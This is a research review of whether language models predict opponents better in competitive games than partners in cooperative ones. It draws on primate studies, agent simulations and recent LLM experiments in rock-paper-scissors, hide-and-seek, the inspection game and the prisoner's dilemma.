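# Do language models model other players better in competitive games than in cooperative ones?

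## What opponent modeling is, and why competition might sharpen it

Opponent modeling means forming and using an estimate of what another player believes, wants or will do. The term comes from work on game-playing programs, where the other player is usually a rival. Here it also covers partners, because players need to predict their moves too. Examples include a poker player noticing that a rival bluffs when short of chips and a bridge player inferring a partner's cards from the partner's bid.

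Researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play both competitive and cooperative games. The fully or partly competitive games include Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers form and betray alliances, and Avalon and Werewolf, party games in which some players conceal their roles. The cooperative games include Hanabi, a card game that is the standard test of this kind. The idea that a player might predict rivals better than partners comes from research on chimpanzees in the early 2000s, and later simulations of strategic reasoning gave it a theoretical basis.

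### Orders, levels and kinds of game

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to predict their behavior from these. A player uses first-order theory of mind to reason about what another player thinks or intends, and second-order theory of mind to reason about what that other player thinks someone else, often the first player, is thinking. De Weerd and Verheij, in *The Advantage of Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, give the example of Alice knowing that Bob knows that she wrote a novel under a pseudonym. They note that adults generally reason well at this order, while children under about six cannot apply it correctly.

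A player can also predict an opponent's moves without theory of mind. For example, someone might play paper because their rival has thrown rock in six of the last ten rounds, without considering what the rival believes. Researchers call this zero-order reasoning, and it can score well against a predictable player.

Economists use a similar scheme, called level-k reasoning, which counts a player's steps of strategic reasoning as levels. In one game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players name numbers at random, so their average is about 50. A level-1 player expects that and names 33. A level-2 player expects the others to be level-1 players and names 22. Each player above level 0 chooses a best response to the level below, meaning the action that earns the most given a forecast of what the others will do. In a variant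 called the cognitive hierarchy, each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) cites one estimate that about 20% of human players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2, with dwindling shares above that.

Reasoning more deeply does not always help. Against level-0 players, the winning number is about 33, so the level-2 player's guess of 22 loses to a guess of 33. More generally, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) concluded in *Game Theory of Mind* that if players reason only to a finite depth, each must estimate the other's depth to respond optimally.

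Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a common-payoff game, such as Hanabi, all players receive the same score. In mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook case, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. The board game Diplomacy and most negotiations are also mixed-motive, so "competitive" and "cooperative" often describe a tendency within a game more than a type of game.

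### Three claims in one question

The claim that competition improves opponent modeling could mean that competition makes good modeling more necessary. This is a claim about games, so it would hold for any player, human or artificial. One can test it by comparing how much a player loses by modeling a rival badly with how much the player loses by modeling a partner badly.

Competition might instead make a language model use an ability it already has. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, split a theory-of-mind task into two steps: deciding whether to attribute mental states and how deeply, then reasoning correctly at that depth. A model might be capable of second-order reasoning but not start it unprompted. They argue that most benchmarks cannot detect this failure because the wording of the question reveals the depth required. To check, they asked three OpenAI models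 to name the order of theory of mind that each question in two existing benchmarks required. GPT-3.5-turbo did poorly, GPT-4o-mini did well and GPT-4o was nearly perfect. These models are long out of date, but the result is more about the benchmarks than the models. If a rival triggers modeling that a partner does not, competition affects the first step, and the clean test is to keep the model and task fixed and change only whether the other player is a rival or a partner.

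Finally, training on competition might make a model better at modeling other players than training on cooperation does. Testing this would require training one copy of a model on competitive games and another on cooperative tasks, then giving both the same forecasting problems. Observing that an already trained model plays Diplomacy well would not answer the question.

One of the three claims can be true while another is false. Competition could make modeling more necessary even if language models still failed to account for their rivals' intentions. A model could also predict its rivals well because of what it learned from purely cooperative material.

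### Why the score does not measure the modeling

Suppose Alice chooses action 1 with probability 0.7 and action 2 with probability 0.3 in every round. Bob earns +1 when he succeeds and −1 when he fails. If his aim is to match her, his best response is always to choose action 1, and he earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 a round on average. If his aim is to mismatch her, his best response is always to choose action 2, which succeeds whenever she chooses action 1, so he again averages 0.4. As long as Alice's probabilities stay fixed, modeling her is therefore no more valuable to Bob in the competitive game than in the cooperative one.

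Now suppose Alice can adapt, and that she chooses action 1 with probability p. Bob's best response then earns him |2p − 1| a round on average. If Alice loses whenever Bob wins, she has reason to remove the pattern, and once she reaches p = 0.5 his best response earns zero, however accurate his forecast. If she instead earns the same as Bob whenever they match, she has reason to strengthen the pattern. Bob earns 0.8 a round at p = 0.9 and the full 1 at p = 1, where "always action 1" is a fixed convention that he could follow without any model of Alice.

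So a perfect forecaster can earn nothing against a good rival, and a player who forecasts nothing can earn the maximum with a partner whose play has settled. Even while Alice stays at 0.7, Bob's score is a poor measure of his forecast. If he aims to match her, he chooses action 1 every time and earns 0.4, whether he puts her probability at 0.51 or 0.99. A Bob who knows the true figure but chooses action 1 in only 70% of rounds matches her 58% of the time and earns 0.16, the lowest score of the three despite the best forecast. Because payoff alone cannot measure modeling, an experiment has to score forecasts separately.

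### The chimpanzee experiments

*Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks* (Hare and Tomasello, 2004) reports four experiments using two tasks. In the object choice task, the chimpanzee had to pick the container that held food. In the other task, it had to discriminate between locations. The chimpanzees did each task with a cooperator and with a competitor, and they did better on both tasks when competing. There was some evidence that competing against other chimpanzees helped especially in the location task.

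In the object choice task, chimpanzees failed to find the food when a helpful human pointed at the right container. The same chimpanzees knew where to look when a competitive human reached toward the container but could not get the food, even though the arm looked much the same in both cases. Herrmann and Tomasello (2006), in *Apes’ and children’s understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, suggested that chimpanzees understand another's goals in a contest but not a gesture meant to help.

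However, this comparison changes the type of gesture as well as whether the setting is competitive. Reaching shows a goal directly, while pointing is a message whose meaning depends on the pointer's motive. Herrmann and Tomasello therefore used gestures that were both messages. One experimenter pointed at the baited container and said "Look here"; another held out a palm toward it and firmly told the ape not to take that one. The apes still did modestly better with the prohibition. Children aged 18 months showed the same pattern, while those aged 24 months showed the reverse.

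Later experiments found the opposite. *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures* (MacLean and Hare, 2015) used the same pointing gesture throughout, with two visible pieces of banana. The gesture indicated the piece they could have for half the apes, and the piece they could not have for the other half. *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* (Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues, 2017) matched the cooperative and competitive conditions even more closely. A barrier hid part of an apparatus from the subject's partner. In the cooperative version, both players got food if they chose the same part, so the subject did best to act in view. In the competitive version, the partner was still trying to match, but the subject got food only if they ended up with different parts, so it did best to act behind the barrier. The table gives the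 share of correct choices in these studies; guessing would yield 50%.

| Study | Subjects | With a cooperator | With a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and Tomasello | 12 apes | 56% | 69% |
| MacLean and Hare, visible food | 40 apes | 69% | 42% |
| Grueneisen and colleagues | 12 apes | 68% | 44% |
| Grueneisen and colleagues | 48 four-year-olds | 53% | 71% |

These figures do not establish that apes are better cooperators than competitors. In MacLean and Hare's competitive condition, the animals tended to go where the hand pointed, which was the wrong place, and they improved in the second session. Their errors may reflect poor restraint more than poor understanding. Grueneisen and colleagues warn that their apes may have understood the cooperative set-up better, and they decline to conclude that cooperation brings out more skill. The later work does show that competition has no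 general advantage. Its advantage depends heavily on the task, and it shrinks or reverses when the two conditions closely resemble each other.

A separate dispute is even more relevant to language models, because it concerns the difference between getting a good payoff and modeling the other player. In 2000 Hare and colleagues reported that chimpanzees take account of what a rival can see. A low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one entered an arena with two pieces of food, one behind a barrier where only the low-ranking animal could see it. That animal tended to head for the hidden piece first, and more often ended up with it. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, repeated and extended this work in eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. In most of the relevant tests the low-ranking animals again ended up with more hidden than visible food, but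 they did not reach for the hidden piece first. The dominant animal usually took the piece in the open, which left the hidden one.

An animal's payoff is the food it ends up with, but its first reach, made before the rival enters, is better evidence of whether it predicted what the rival would do. Here the two measures disagreed. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also turned the barrier sideways so that it hid nothing, and found that the food beside it drew first reaches at least as strongly as when the barrier hid the food. The researchers concluded that assuming the animals know what others see did not help predict their behavior.

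Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, however, found that low-ranking chimpanzees did target the hidden piece in some food contests, and that the space in which they competed was critical. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli had used a somewhat smaller arena than the original study, with the food closer together. This layout may partly explain their negative result, but their point about measurement stands either way.

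Even a firm result about chimpanzees might not generalize to humans, or to systems that learn from human writing. Moll and Tomasello (2007), in *Cooperation and human cognition*, accept that competition drove the evolution of primate cognition in general, but propose that cooperation drove the evolution of what is distinctive about human cognition. Part of their evidence comes from joint tasks and games in which an adult suddenly stopped taking part. Every child of 18 or 24 months tried at least once to bring the adult back in, but none of the three young chimpanzees did. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* objects to this proposal on the grounds that monkey and ape societies are themselves cooperative, since living in groups is a shared defense against predators, and that a special explanation for one species should be a last resort.

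If Moll and Tomasello are right, language models learn from text written by the species with the strongest cooperative skills, and the chimpanzee pattern is a poor guide to what they will do. But nobody has shown that the history of the human ability matters for language models. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI, say it is unresolved whether the causal basis of theory of mind in living creatures matters for artificial systems.

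### When deeper modeling pays

Wagner and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that players in a cooperative task can manage with very shallow modeling because they can rely on a common policy, such as a social norm, while players in a contest benefit from deeper modeling, which protects them against deception. A player may miss a malicious intention by modeling others only shallowly, but reasoning deeply about a partner may lead a player to suspect harm where none exists.

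The cooperative half of this argument is based on simulations by Devaine and colleagues, who built artificial players of five depths, numbered 0 to 4. A depth-0 player tracks how often the other player has chosen each action. A depth-1 player assumes that it faces a depth-0 player and works out what that player expects. Each deeper player assumes that the other is shallower than itself and has to learn by how much. All of them update their estimates by the rules of probability, then choose the action with the higher expected payoff, with a little randomness. Every pairing played two games over hundreds of rounds. One was hide-and-seek, a zero-sum game in which one player wins by matching the other's action and the other wins by mismatching. The other was the "battle of the sexes", in which both players want to choose the same action but each prefers a different one.

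In hide-and-seek the deeper player won on average, but its margin shrank as the gap in depth grew, because a deeper player has more unknowns to estimate. Depth mattered much less in the battle of the sexes. Two depth-0 players failed to coordinate, as did two depth-1 players, but depth beyond 2 brought no further gain. Devaine and colleagues then let the types reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. Only the deepest type survived under pure competition, while a mixture of depths 1 and 2 survived under pure cooperation.

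This supports the claim that competition makes deep modeling more necessary, with some reservations. Depths 1 and 2 correspond roughly to first-order and second-order theory of mind, and "very shallow" is a strong description of players who reason about what a partner expects of them. The players who only counted past moves also died out under cooperation, except when each pair met for a single round. Finally, the two players in the battle of the sexes disagree about which outcome is best, so the result may not carry over to a common-payoff game like Hanabi, in which players share one score but hold different information.

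The simulations also recorded how well each player's forecasts tracked the other's true tendencies, and forecasts were more accurate in the cooperative game. In hide-and-seek, players of equal depth forecast each other no better than chance, and shallower players were systematically wrong about deeper ones. In the battle of the sexes, most pairings forecast each other accurately, and a player gained from having a deeper partner. The failure between equals comes partly from the design, since every player wrongly assumes that the other is shallower. But the worked example supports the same conclusion, because forecasts depend on patterns that good partners supply and good rivals erase. Competition can reward the deeper modeler and still produce worse forecasts, so this theory gives no reason to expect language models to predict rivals more accurately than partners.

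De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested how much depth competition rewards by pitting agents of different orders against one another in four competitive games. Their *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014) used a less abstract setting, in which agents traded with one another. First-order theory of mind helped agents make better trades, and second-order agents did better still because they considered the competing offers that others might make. Returns diminished above the second order, as they had in more abstract settings. Beside these results, the survival of only the depth-4 type in Devaine and colleagues' work seems less impressive, because even a slim advantage is enough to eliminate every other type in a winner-take-all process. In these simulations, the depth that helps in competition is only slightly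 greater than the depth that helps in coordination.

Neither set of simulations trains anything, so neither bears directly on the claim that competition builds a stronger ability. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) come closer in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*. They let small artificial neural networks evolve while playing cooperative dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and found that selection for good decisions in these games can favor greater cognitive ability. They describe a Machiavellian arms race in which intelligent strategies then selected for still more intelligence. This result counts against any simple version of the training claim, but the dilemmas were mixed-motive, and each network could still gain by exploiting the other. The temptation to cheat may therefore be enough to start the race, even without an outright enemy.

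## Rock-paper-scissors, inspection and hide-and-seek against programmed opponents

A programmed opponent computes the probability of its next move before it acts. Researchers who know the program can therefore compare a language model's forecast with the true probability, instead of judging the forecast by a single noisy move or by the score.

Several groups have tested language models against programmed opponents in small games where a player gains by predicting what the opponent will do. None of them compared this with play alongside a cooperative partner, so their results show how well models predict opponents but not whether competition improves their predictions.

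### How a programmed opponent reasons

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee in effect earns 50 points for working when inspected or shirking when not inspected, and nothing otherwise. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play 150 rounds as the employee against a program whose settings came from human play in an earlier experiment.

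The program keeps an estimate, w, of the probability that the employee will work. After each round it moves w 30% of the way toward what the employee just did. If w was 0.5 and the employee shirked, w falls to 0.35. The program then adjusts w for the effect of its own last move on the employee's expectations. Suppose it inspected, and it estimates that the employee had expected this with probability 0.5. The employee should now expect more inspections and be more likely to work, so the program raises w by 0.1 × 0.5, to 0.40. Finally, it skips the next inspection with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.5(5w − 1))), which is about 0.82.

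In that case, an employee who predicts an 18% chance of inspection is exactly right, whether or not an inspection follows. If the employee keeps shirking until w drops to 0.1, the chance of inspection rises to about 68%.

Sohail and colleagues call this program second-order because they count keeping a tally of past moves as first-order reasoning. In this report's numbering, keeping the tally is zero-order reasoning, and the program is first-order because it also accounts for what the employee expects.

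An employee can also ignore all of this and choose by coin toss. Whatever the employer does, the choice will be right half the time, so the employee will average 25 points a round.

### Predicting before choosing

Social chain-of-thought is a prompt that asks a model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. It comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), where it helped GPT-4 coordinate with another player. Sohail and colleagues tried it on three models in the inspection game, but not on GPT-5, which already deliberates before answering.

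They also looked for the cognitive model that best matched each group's choices. Each model is a set of equations that turns a player's past experience into a probability for each choice. Under reinforcement learning, the player repeats whatever has worked and ignores the opponent. Under fictitious play, the player tracks how often the opponent has made each move and responds to that. Under influence play, the player also accounts for how their own moves change the opponent's expectations, as the programmed employer does.

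| Player | Points per round, ordinary prompt | Points per round, social chain-of-thought | Best fit, ordinary prompt | Best fit, social chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | not tested | influence play | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | no learning model | influence play |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | reinforcement learning | fictitious play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | reinforcement learning | influence play |
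| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | influence play | not tested |

The prompt helped every model that received it, and with it GPT-4.1 did as well as people. But these gains are less impressive when compared with the coin toss. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5%, so the employer learned to inspect. A model can do better against that employer just by becoming less predictable, and across all the groups, those that switched more often between working and shirking earned more.

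The models' stated predictions support this reading. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's move better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. If each model always acted on its prediction, the payoffs imply that the predictions were right in about 56%, 50% and 45% of rounds, respectively. Gemini gained eight points a round from the prompt even though the predictions it elicited were less accurate than random guesses.

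### Opponents of increasing depth

In their second game, rock-paper-scissors, Sohail and colleagues varied how deeply the programmed opponent reasoned. A level-0 player tends to repeat its habitual moves. A level-1 player expects its opponent to do this and counters it. A level-2 player considers that its opponent may be countering its habits. Each block lasted 40 rounds, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The researchers called the moves J, Q and Z because models choose some of the usual names more often than others.

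GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek at every level of opponent sophistication. Its average score rose by 0.057 points a round with each level, while people's fell by 0.032 and DeepSeek's by 0.233. Social chain-of-thought halved DeepSeek's decline but did not change its overall score.

The deeper opponent was easier to beat. These programs never reason beyond their assigned level, so a player who can go one step further may find a level-2 program as predictable as a level-0 one. People were at a disadvantage because they had three seconds to choose and had to remember past rounds, while each model's prompt listed the last ten.

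The cognitive model that best fit people's choices was CHASE, in which a player keeps revising a belief about the opponent's level. CHASE also best fit DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt, but with social chain-of-thought DeepSeek's choices looked more like fictitious play, a shallower strategy, so the prompt does not always lead to deeper reasoning. GPT-5 was best fit by a related model, ToMk, which also simulates opponents of several depths but updates its confidence in each by a simpler rule. When Sohail and colleagues used CHASE to estimate what each player believed, GPT-5 appeared to adapt to all three levels, while people clearly adapted only to the simplest.

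The study covered 251 people and 2,099 model agents. Each agent is one run of one of the four models. Runs of the same model with the same prompt behaved almost identically, so the agents varied less than the same number of people would.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) also found that strong models do better than people at rock-paper-scissors. The leading models won more often than 411 people did over 300 rounds against 15 programmed opponents. An automated search then looked for short programs that reproduce each player's choices. The program it found for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained a richer model of the opponent than the one for people. Wang and colleagues caution that such programs may not reflect what actually causes the behavior.

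Older models could miss much simpler patterns. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), GPT-4o played inside a scaffold meant to help it form hypotheses about its opponent. It scored below chance against a program that copied its previous move, a pattern people readily notice.

### From history to forecast to payoff

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested each step between seeing an opponent's moves and scoring points. They used the hide-and-seek game from Devaine and colleagues' simulations, which has two hiding places and one point won or lost each round. Most conditions had 20 matches of 50 rounds. The main opponents were the artificial players from those simulations at depths 0, 1 and 2, and three simpler programs served as controls.

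A successful player gets from history to payoff in a chain of steps:

1. The history of past moves and payoffs leads to a forecast, the probability that the opponent will choose place 1.
2. The forecast leads to a best response. A seeker should go to the more likely place and a hider should avoid it.
3. The player acts, which may or may not follow the best response.
4. The two players' actions determine the payoff and become part of the history for the next round.

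A failure can occur at any of these steps, and luck can hide it. Xie and colleagues therefore scored forecasts separately, by the average squared difference between the forecast and the program's true probability, so a perfect score is zero. The natural baseline is to forecast 0.5 every time, regardless of the history.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good moves. Against the depth-2 opponent, the untrained model lost an average of 13.5 points a match as seeker and 14.4 as hider. After training, it gained 2.3 as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. A second version, also trained to name the opponent's strategy and next move, played better in both roles too. But on a set of recorded histories, its forecasts had an error of 0.131, which was lower than the untrained model's 0.168 but much higher than the 0.052 from always forecasting 0.5. Its reports of what the opponent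 believed were also less accurate than a constant answer.

This forecasting test used only six matches, and it derived each forecast from the model's relative confidence in two possible answers, which may differ from the probability the model would give if asked. A separate experiment with reinforcement learning produced a similar result. After training, the model's prediction, best response and final move agreed with one another more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were still worse than a constant forecast of 0.5.

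Xie and colleagues also tried a prompt similar to social chain-of-thought that had the model identify the opponent's strategy, predict its next move and work out the best response before choosing. Against the depth-2 opponent, the prompt raised GPT-5.4's payoff by 9 points a match as hider but had no clear effect as seeker. It lowered Qwen2.5-32B's payoff by 27 to 32 points a match against a program that repeats a winning move and changes after a loss. The open-model comparison was less tightly controlled, but the losses are large. So the benefit Sohail and colleagues found in the inspection game evidently does not extend to every model and opponent.

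### Using a belief and inferring one

A model may forecast poorly because it cannot calculate what an opponent will do, or because it cannot infer from the history what the opponent believes. Xie and colleagues distinguished between these explanations with GPT-5.4.

When given the opponent's exact rules, GPT-5.4 computed the probability of the next move to within 0.001 in 96% of cases, so it could evidently do the calculation. In 24 matches, it had to forecast from the history alone, without knowing the rules or the opponent's identity. Its error was 0.064 when it reported only the forecast and 0.059 when it also reported the opponent's belief, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The belief reports had an error of 0.027, about twice the error from reporting the same value every time.

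A predictor that Xie and colleagues had trained on other matches with these opponents had a forecast error of only 0.019 when given the same moves. That training makes the comparison unfair, but the result shows that the history contained enough information for much better forecasts.

In another test on six matches, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief in place of the model's own estimate. The forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and the model chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36. Beliefs taken from other matches did not help in the same way, so the content of the belief mattered. However, the belief is easy to use here. If a hider expects the seeker at place 1, it will probably hide at place 2, so the seeker needs only one step of reasoning to find it.

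Training helped with inference, but only partly. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the opponent's true probabilities, with the opponent's type and settings in the prompt, its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. In a new set of matches, removing those details from the prompt raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. After further training with the details left out of half the examples, the error without them was about a third lower than after the same amount of training with the details always included. Forecasts improved for the depth-1 and depth-2 opponents but got worse for the depth-0 opponent.

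### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Sohail and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 tracks an opponent's depth more accurately than people do. Xie and colleagues find that GPT-5.4, a later model, reports an opponent's beliefs less accurately than a constant guess would. The two studies used different games and opponents. GPT-5 also chose its own moves and could react to the results, whereas GPT-5.4 made forecasts from recorded matches. This difference in the model's role may explain some of the gap.

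The measures also differ in strength. Sohail and colleagues inferred GPT-5's beliefs in both games from its choices, assuming that it reasoned like CHASE, rather than asking it for forecasts. But CHASE and ToMk fitted GPT-5's choices about equally well, and ToMk ranked higher because it is simpler. They also excluded the 45% of rounds in which CHASE indicated no dominant belief. In the remaining rounds, players who seemed to adapt correctly more often did not reliably score higher.

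In the inspection game, influence play best fit Gemini's choices under social chain-of-thought prompting, so by that measure Gemini was anticipating the employer's expectations. Yet its stated predictions of the employer's moves were worse than chance. A good fit shows that choices follow a pattern that a certain kind of reasoner would produce, but other processes can produce the same pattern. The best-fitting model may also fit poorly. For DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt, the best fit was a reinforcement-learning model, which implied that DeepSeek would work in 66% of rounds, when it actually worked in 1.4%.

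The results of Xie and colleagues deserve more weight on prediction, because scoring a forecast against the true probability requires no assumption about how the model reasons. GPT-5's success is still evidence, since a player who consistently beats adaptive opponents must be picking up some regularity in their play. But that regularity could be a pattern in the moves, so GPT-5 may not have represented what its opponents believed.

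### Games that reveal the depth of reasoning

Rock-paper-scissors makes this ambiguity worse. Because the moves beat each other in a cycle, a player who starts from rock and reasons three steps ahead ends up playing rock, the same as a player who does not reason at all. A single throw therefore cannot show how deeply a player reasoned, but many rounds can, because players at different levels respond to different parts of the history.

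In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) built games in which almost every depth of reasoning up to 10 leads to a different action. In one, each player requests between 50 and 70 points and receives that amount. Requesting exactly 2 less than the other player earns 24 extra points, and requesting exactly 1 less earns 8 extra. A level-0 player requests 70. The best response to that is 68, the best response to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

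Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B played this game and three others. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level, and in the other, the model had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models, counting only the exact best response as correct.

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Inferring it from 30 moves |
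|---|---|---|
| Requesting 50 to 70 points | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player version of the request game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 1–3% |

These figures come from fairly consistent past moves, and noisier moves lowered accuracy. Most wrong answers in the auction were one level off, but those in the division game were usually further off. Inference was not always harder. Sonnet did better in both request games when it saw past moves than when it was told the level, because when told, it computed each best response correctly but usually stopped one step short.

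A correct belief did not guarantee a correct action either. When the right request was the minimum of 50, the models identified the opponent's level almost perfectly from its moves, yet they requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials. The models were more accurate in trials where their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet's accuracy was 40% with such a mention and 19% without. Those trials may have been easier, and they made up only 6% of Sonnet's total, so the comparison does not establish that thinking about the opponent's expectations improved accuracy.

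### Beliefs that models do not report

A model may also hold more accurate information about its opponent than its answers show. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to recover hidden facts from a language model's internal activity just before it chose a move. These facts included an opponent's strategy in a repeated game and its private card in a simplified poker game. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the model's answers to the same questions.

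So the poor belief reports in hide-and-seek do not prove that GPT-5.4 lacked the information. But a probe, which is trained to extract information from a model's internal activity, can find information the model does not use. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on the probes' readings would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games, so the probed models made poor use of information they contained. Pushing the models' internal activity toward a particular belief changed their choices only slightly.

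### Predicting people

Programmed opponents allow exact measurement, but people have motives, such as greed and risk aversion, that carry over from one situation to another. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used a social prediction game, where the task is to forecast another player's choices across a series of economic games. The best models came close to human accuracy. People use the player's motives to forecast choices, but the models did not pick up the statistical patterns in those choices, and their accuracy did not improve over the rounds. The models also failed to apply what they had seen of a player to the inspection game.

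The models predicted with near-human accuracy but did not improve with experience, which suggests that they relied on general knowledge of how people behave. That knowledge can produce good forecasts from the first round, against a rival or with a partner, without any model of the particular player.

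## Prisoner's dilemma and coordination games: the same models under different payoffs

In hide-and-seek and the inspection game, the other player is always a rival. Changing the payoffs can make that player closer to a partner while the rest of the experiment stays the same. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* varied the payoffs in this way across 144 different games, each with two players, two options and ten rounds, and tested five language models on them. It then focused on two mixed-motive games, the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes.

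### What the two games demand

In the tables below, Alice chooses the row and Bob chooses the column. The first number is what Alice earns and the second is what Bob earns.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Alice defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

| Battle of the sexes | Bob chooses football | Bob chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
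| Alice chooses ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice doesn't need to predict Bob's move, because defecting earns her more whether he cooperates (10 points instead of 8) or defects (5 instead of 0). Over ten rounds, predicting him becomes useful because his later moves may depend on hers. If Bob plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying her previous move, she earns 55 points by always defecting but 82 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. If he always cooperates, she earns 100 by always defecting. The two strategies look identical as long as Alice cooperates, so she has to judge how Bob would react to a defection before she has tried one.

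In the battle of the sexes, Alice's best choice depends on what Bob does. Football is better only if she thinks Bob will choose it with a probability above 7/17, or about 41%. If Bob alternates, she earns 85 points over ten rounds by alternating with him and 50 by choosing football every time.

A player who ignores the other can do well in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, at least against opponents who do not retaliate, but does badly in the battle of the sexes unless the other gives way. A language model can therefore score well in the first game and poorly in the second without modeling rivals better than partners.

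### GPT-4's unused forecast

GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models, all of which are now long out of date. On average, it earned 87% of the maximum possible score in games of the prisoner's dilemma family and 80% in the family that includes the battle of the sexes. The gap is hard to interpret because GPT-4 could reach the maximum only if the other player always did what suited it. With the payoffs above, two players who took turns perfectly in the battle of the sexes would each earn only 85% of the maximum.

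Matches against simple programs are more informative. One program defected in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every later one. The researchers describe this as unforgiving, but it earned 90 of a possible 95 points because the program did not retaliate. That score is poor evidence that GPT-4 modeled the program, since a player that never forgives a defection would have earned just as much. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds.

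In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 faced a program that alternated between the options, as human players often learn to do. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so they chose the same option in only half the rounds. It did the same with different labels, payoffs and stories around the game.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onward when it was playing, and from round 3 when it was only observing a game between two others. GPT-4 could evidently detect the pattern but did not act on it. With social chain-of-thought, it began to alternate in round 5, the same round in which its predictions had become correct, and the share of matching rounds rose from 50% to 80%.

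### Why a correct forecast can go unused

GPT-4 had to answer with a single letter, so it could not write out any reasoning. It could produce a forecast when asked, but nothing in the procedure made it form one before choosing. Social chain-of-thought adds the forecast to the text the model uses to make its choice. This is probably the main reason the prompt helped, and the timing of the change supports this explanation.

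Asking GPT-4 for a prediction changed its play, even though the payoffs and the program stayed the same. If GPT-4 had been deliberately holding out for its preferred option, it would presumably have kept doing so. Holding out can work against a flexible partner, who may give in and let GPT-4 earn 10 points a round instead of the 8.5 it would average by taking turns.

Xie and colleagues found that models playing hide-and-seek often made the wrong forecast. Here the forecast was right, but the move was not the best response to it. The forecast was also easy, because a player can continue the sequence "football, ballet, football, ballet" by zero-order reasoning, without considering whether the partner is offering to take turns.

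The prompt also helped when GPT-4 played with people. The researchers randomly assigned 195 participants to play both games with either ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. In the battle of the sexes, people paired with the predicting version coordinated more often and earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not clearly change.

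### Coordination in newer models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 newer models from seven developers on 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The models' coordination rates were all between 0.62 and 0.85 and did not differ systematically between developers. Their scores in auctions and other competitive games were also similar. Affonso concludes that models have converged on competent play in both kinds of game.

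The coordination rate is a weak basis for that conclusion. It is the share of rounds in which the two players made the same choice, and it covers six games. One is matching pennies, which has the same structure as hide-and-seek, so the player who wins by mismatching lowers the rate by playing well. Two others are versions of the stag hunt, in which a round counts as coordinated even if both players choose the safe option and miss a better outcome. In the standard version, they then earn 2 points each instead of 4.

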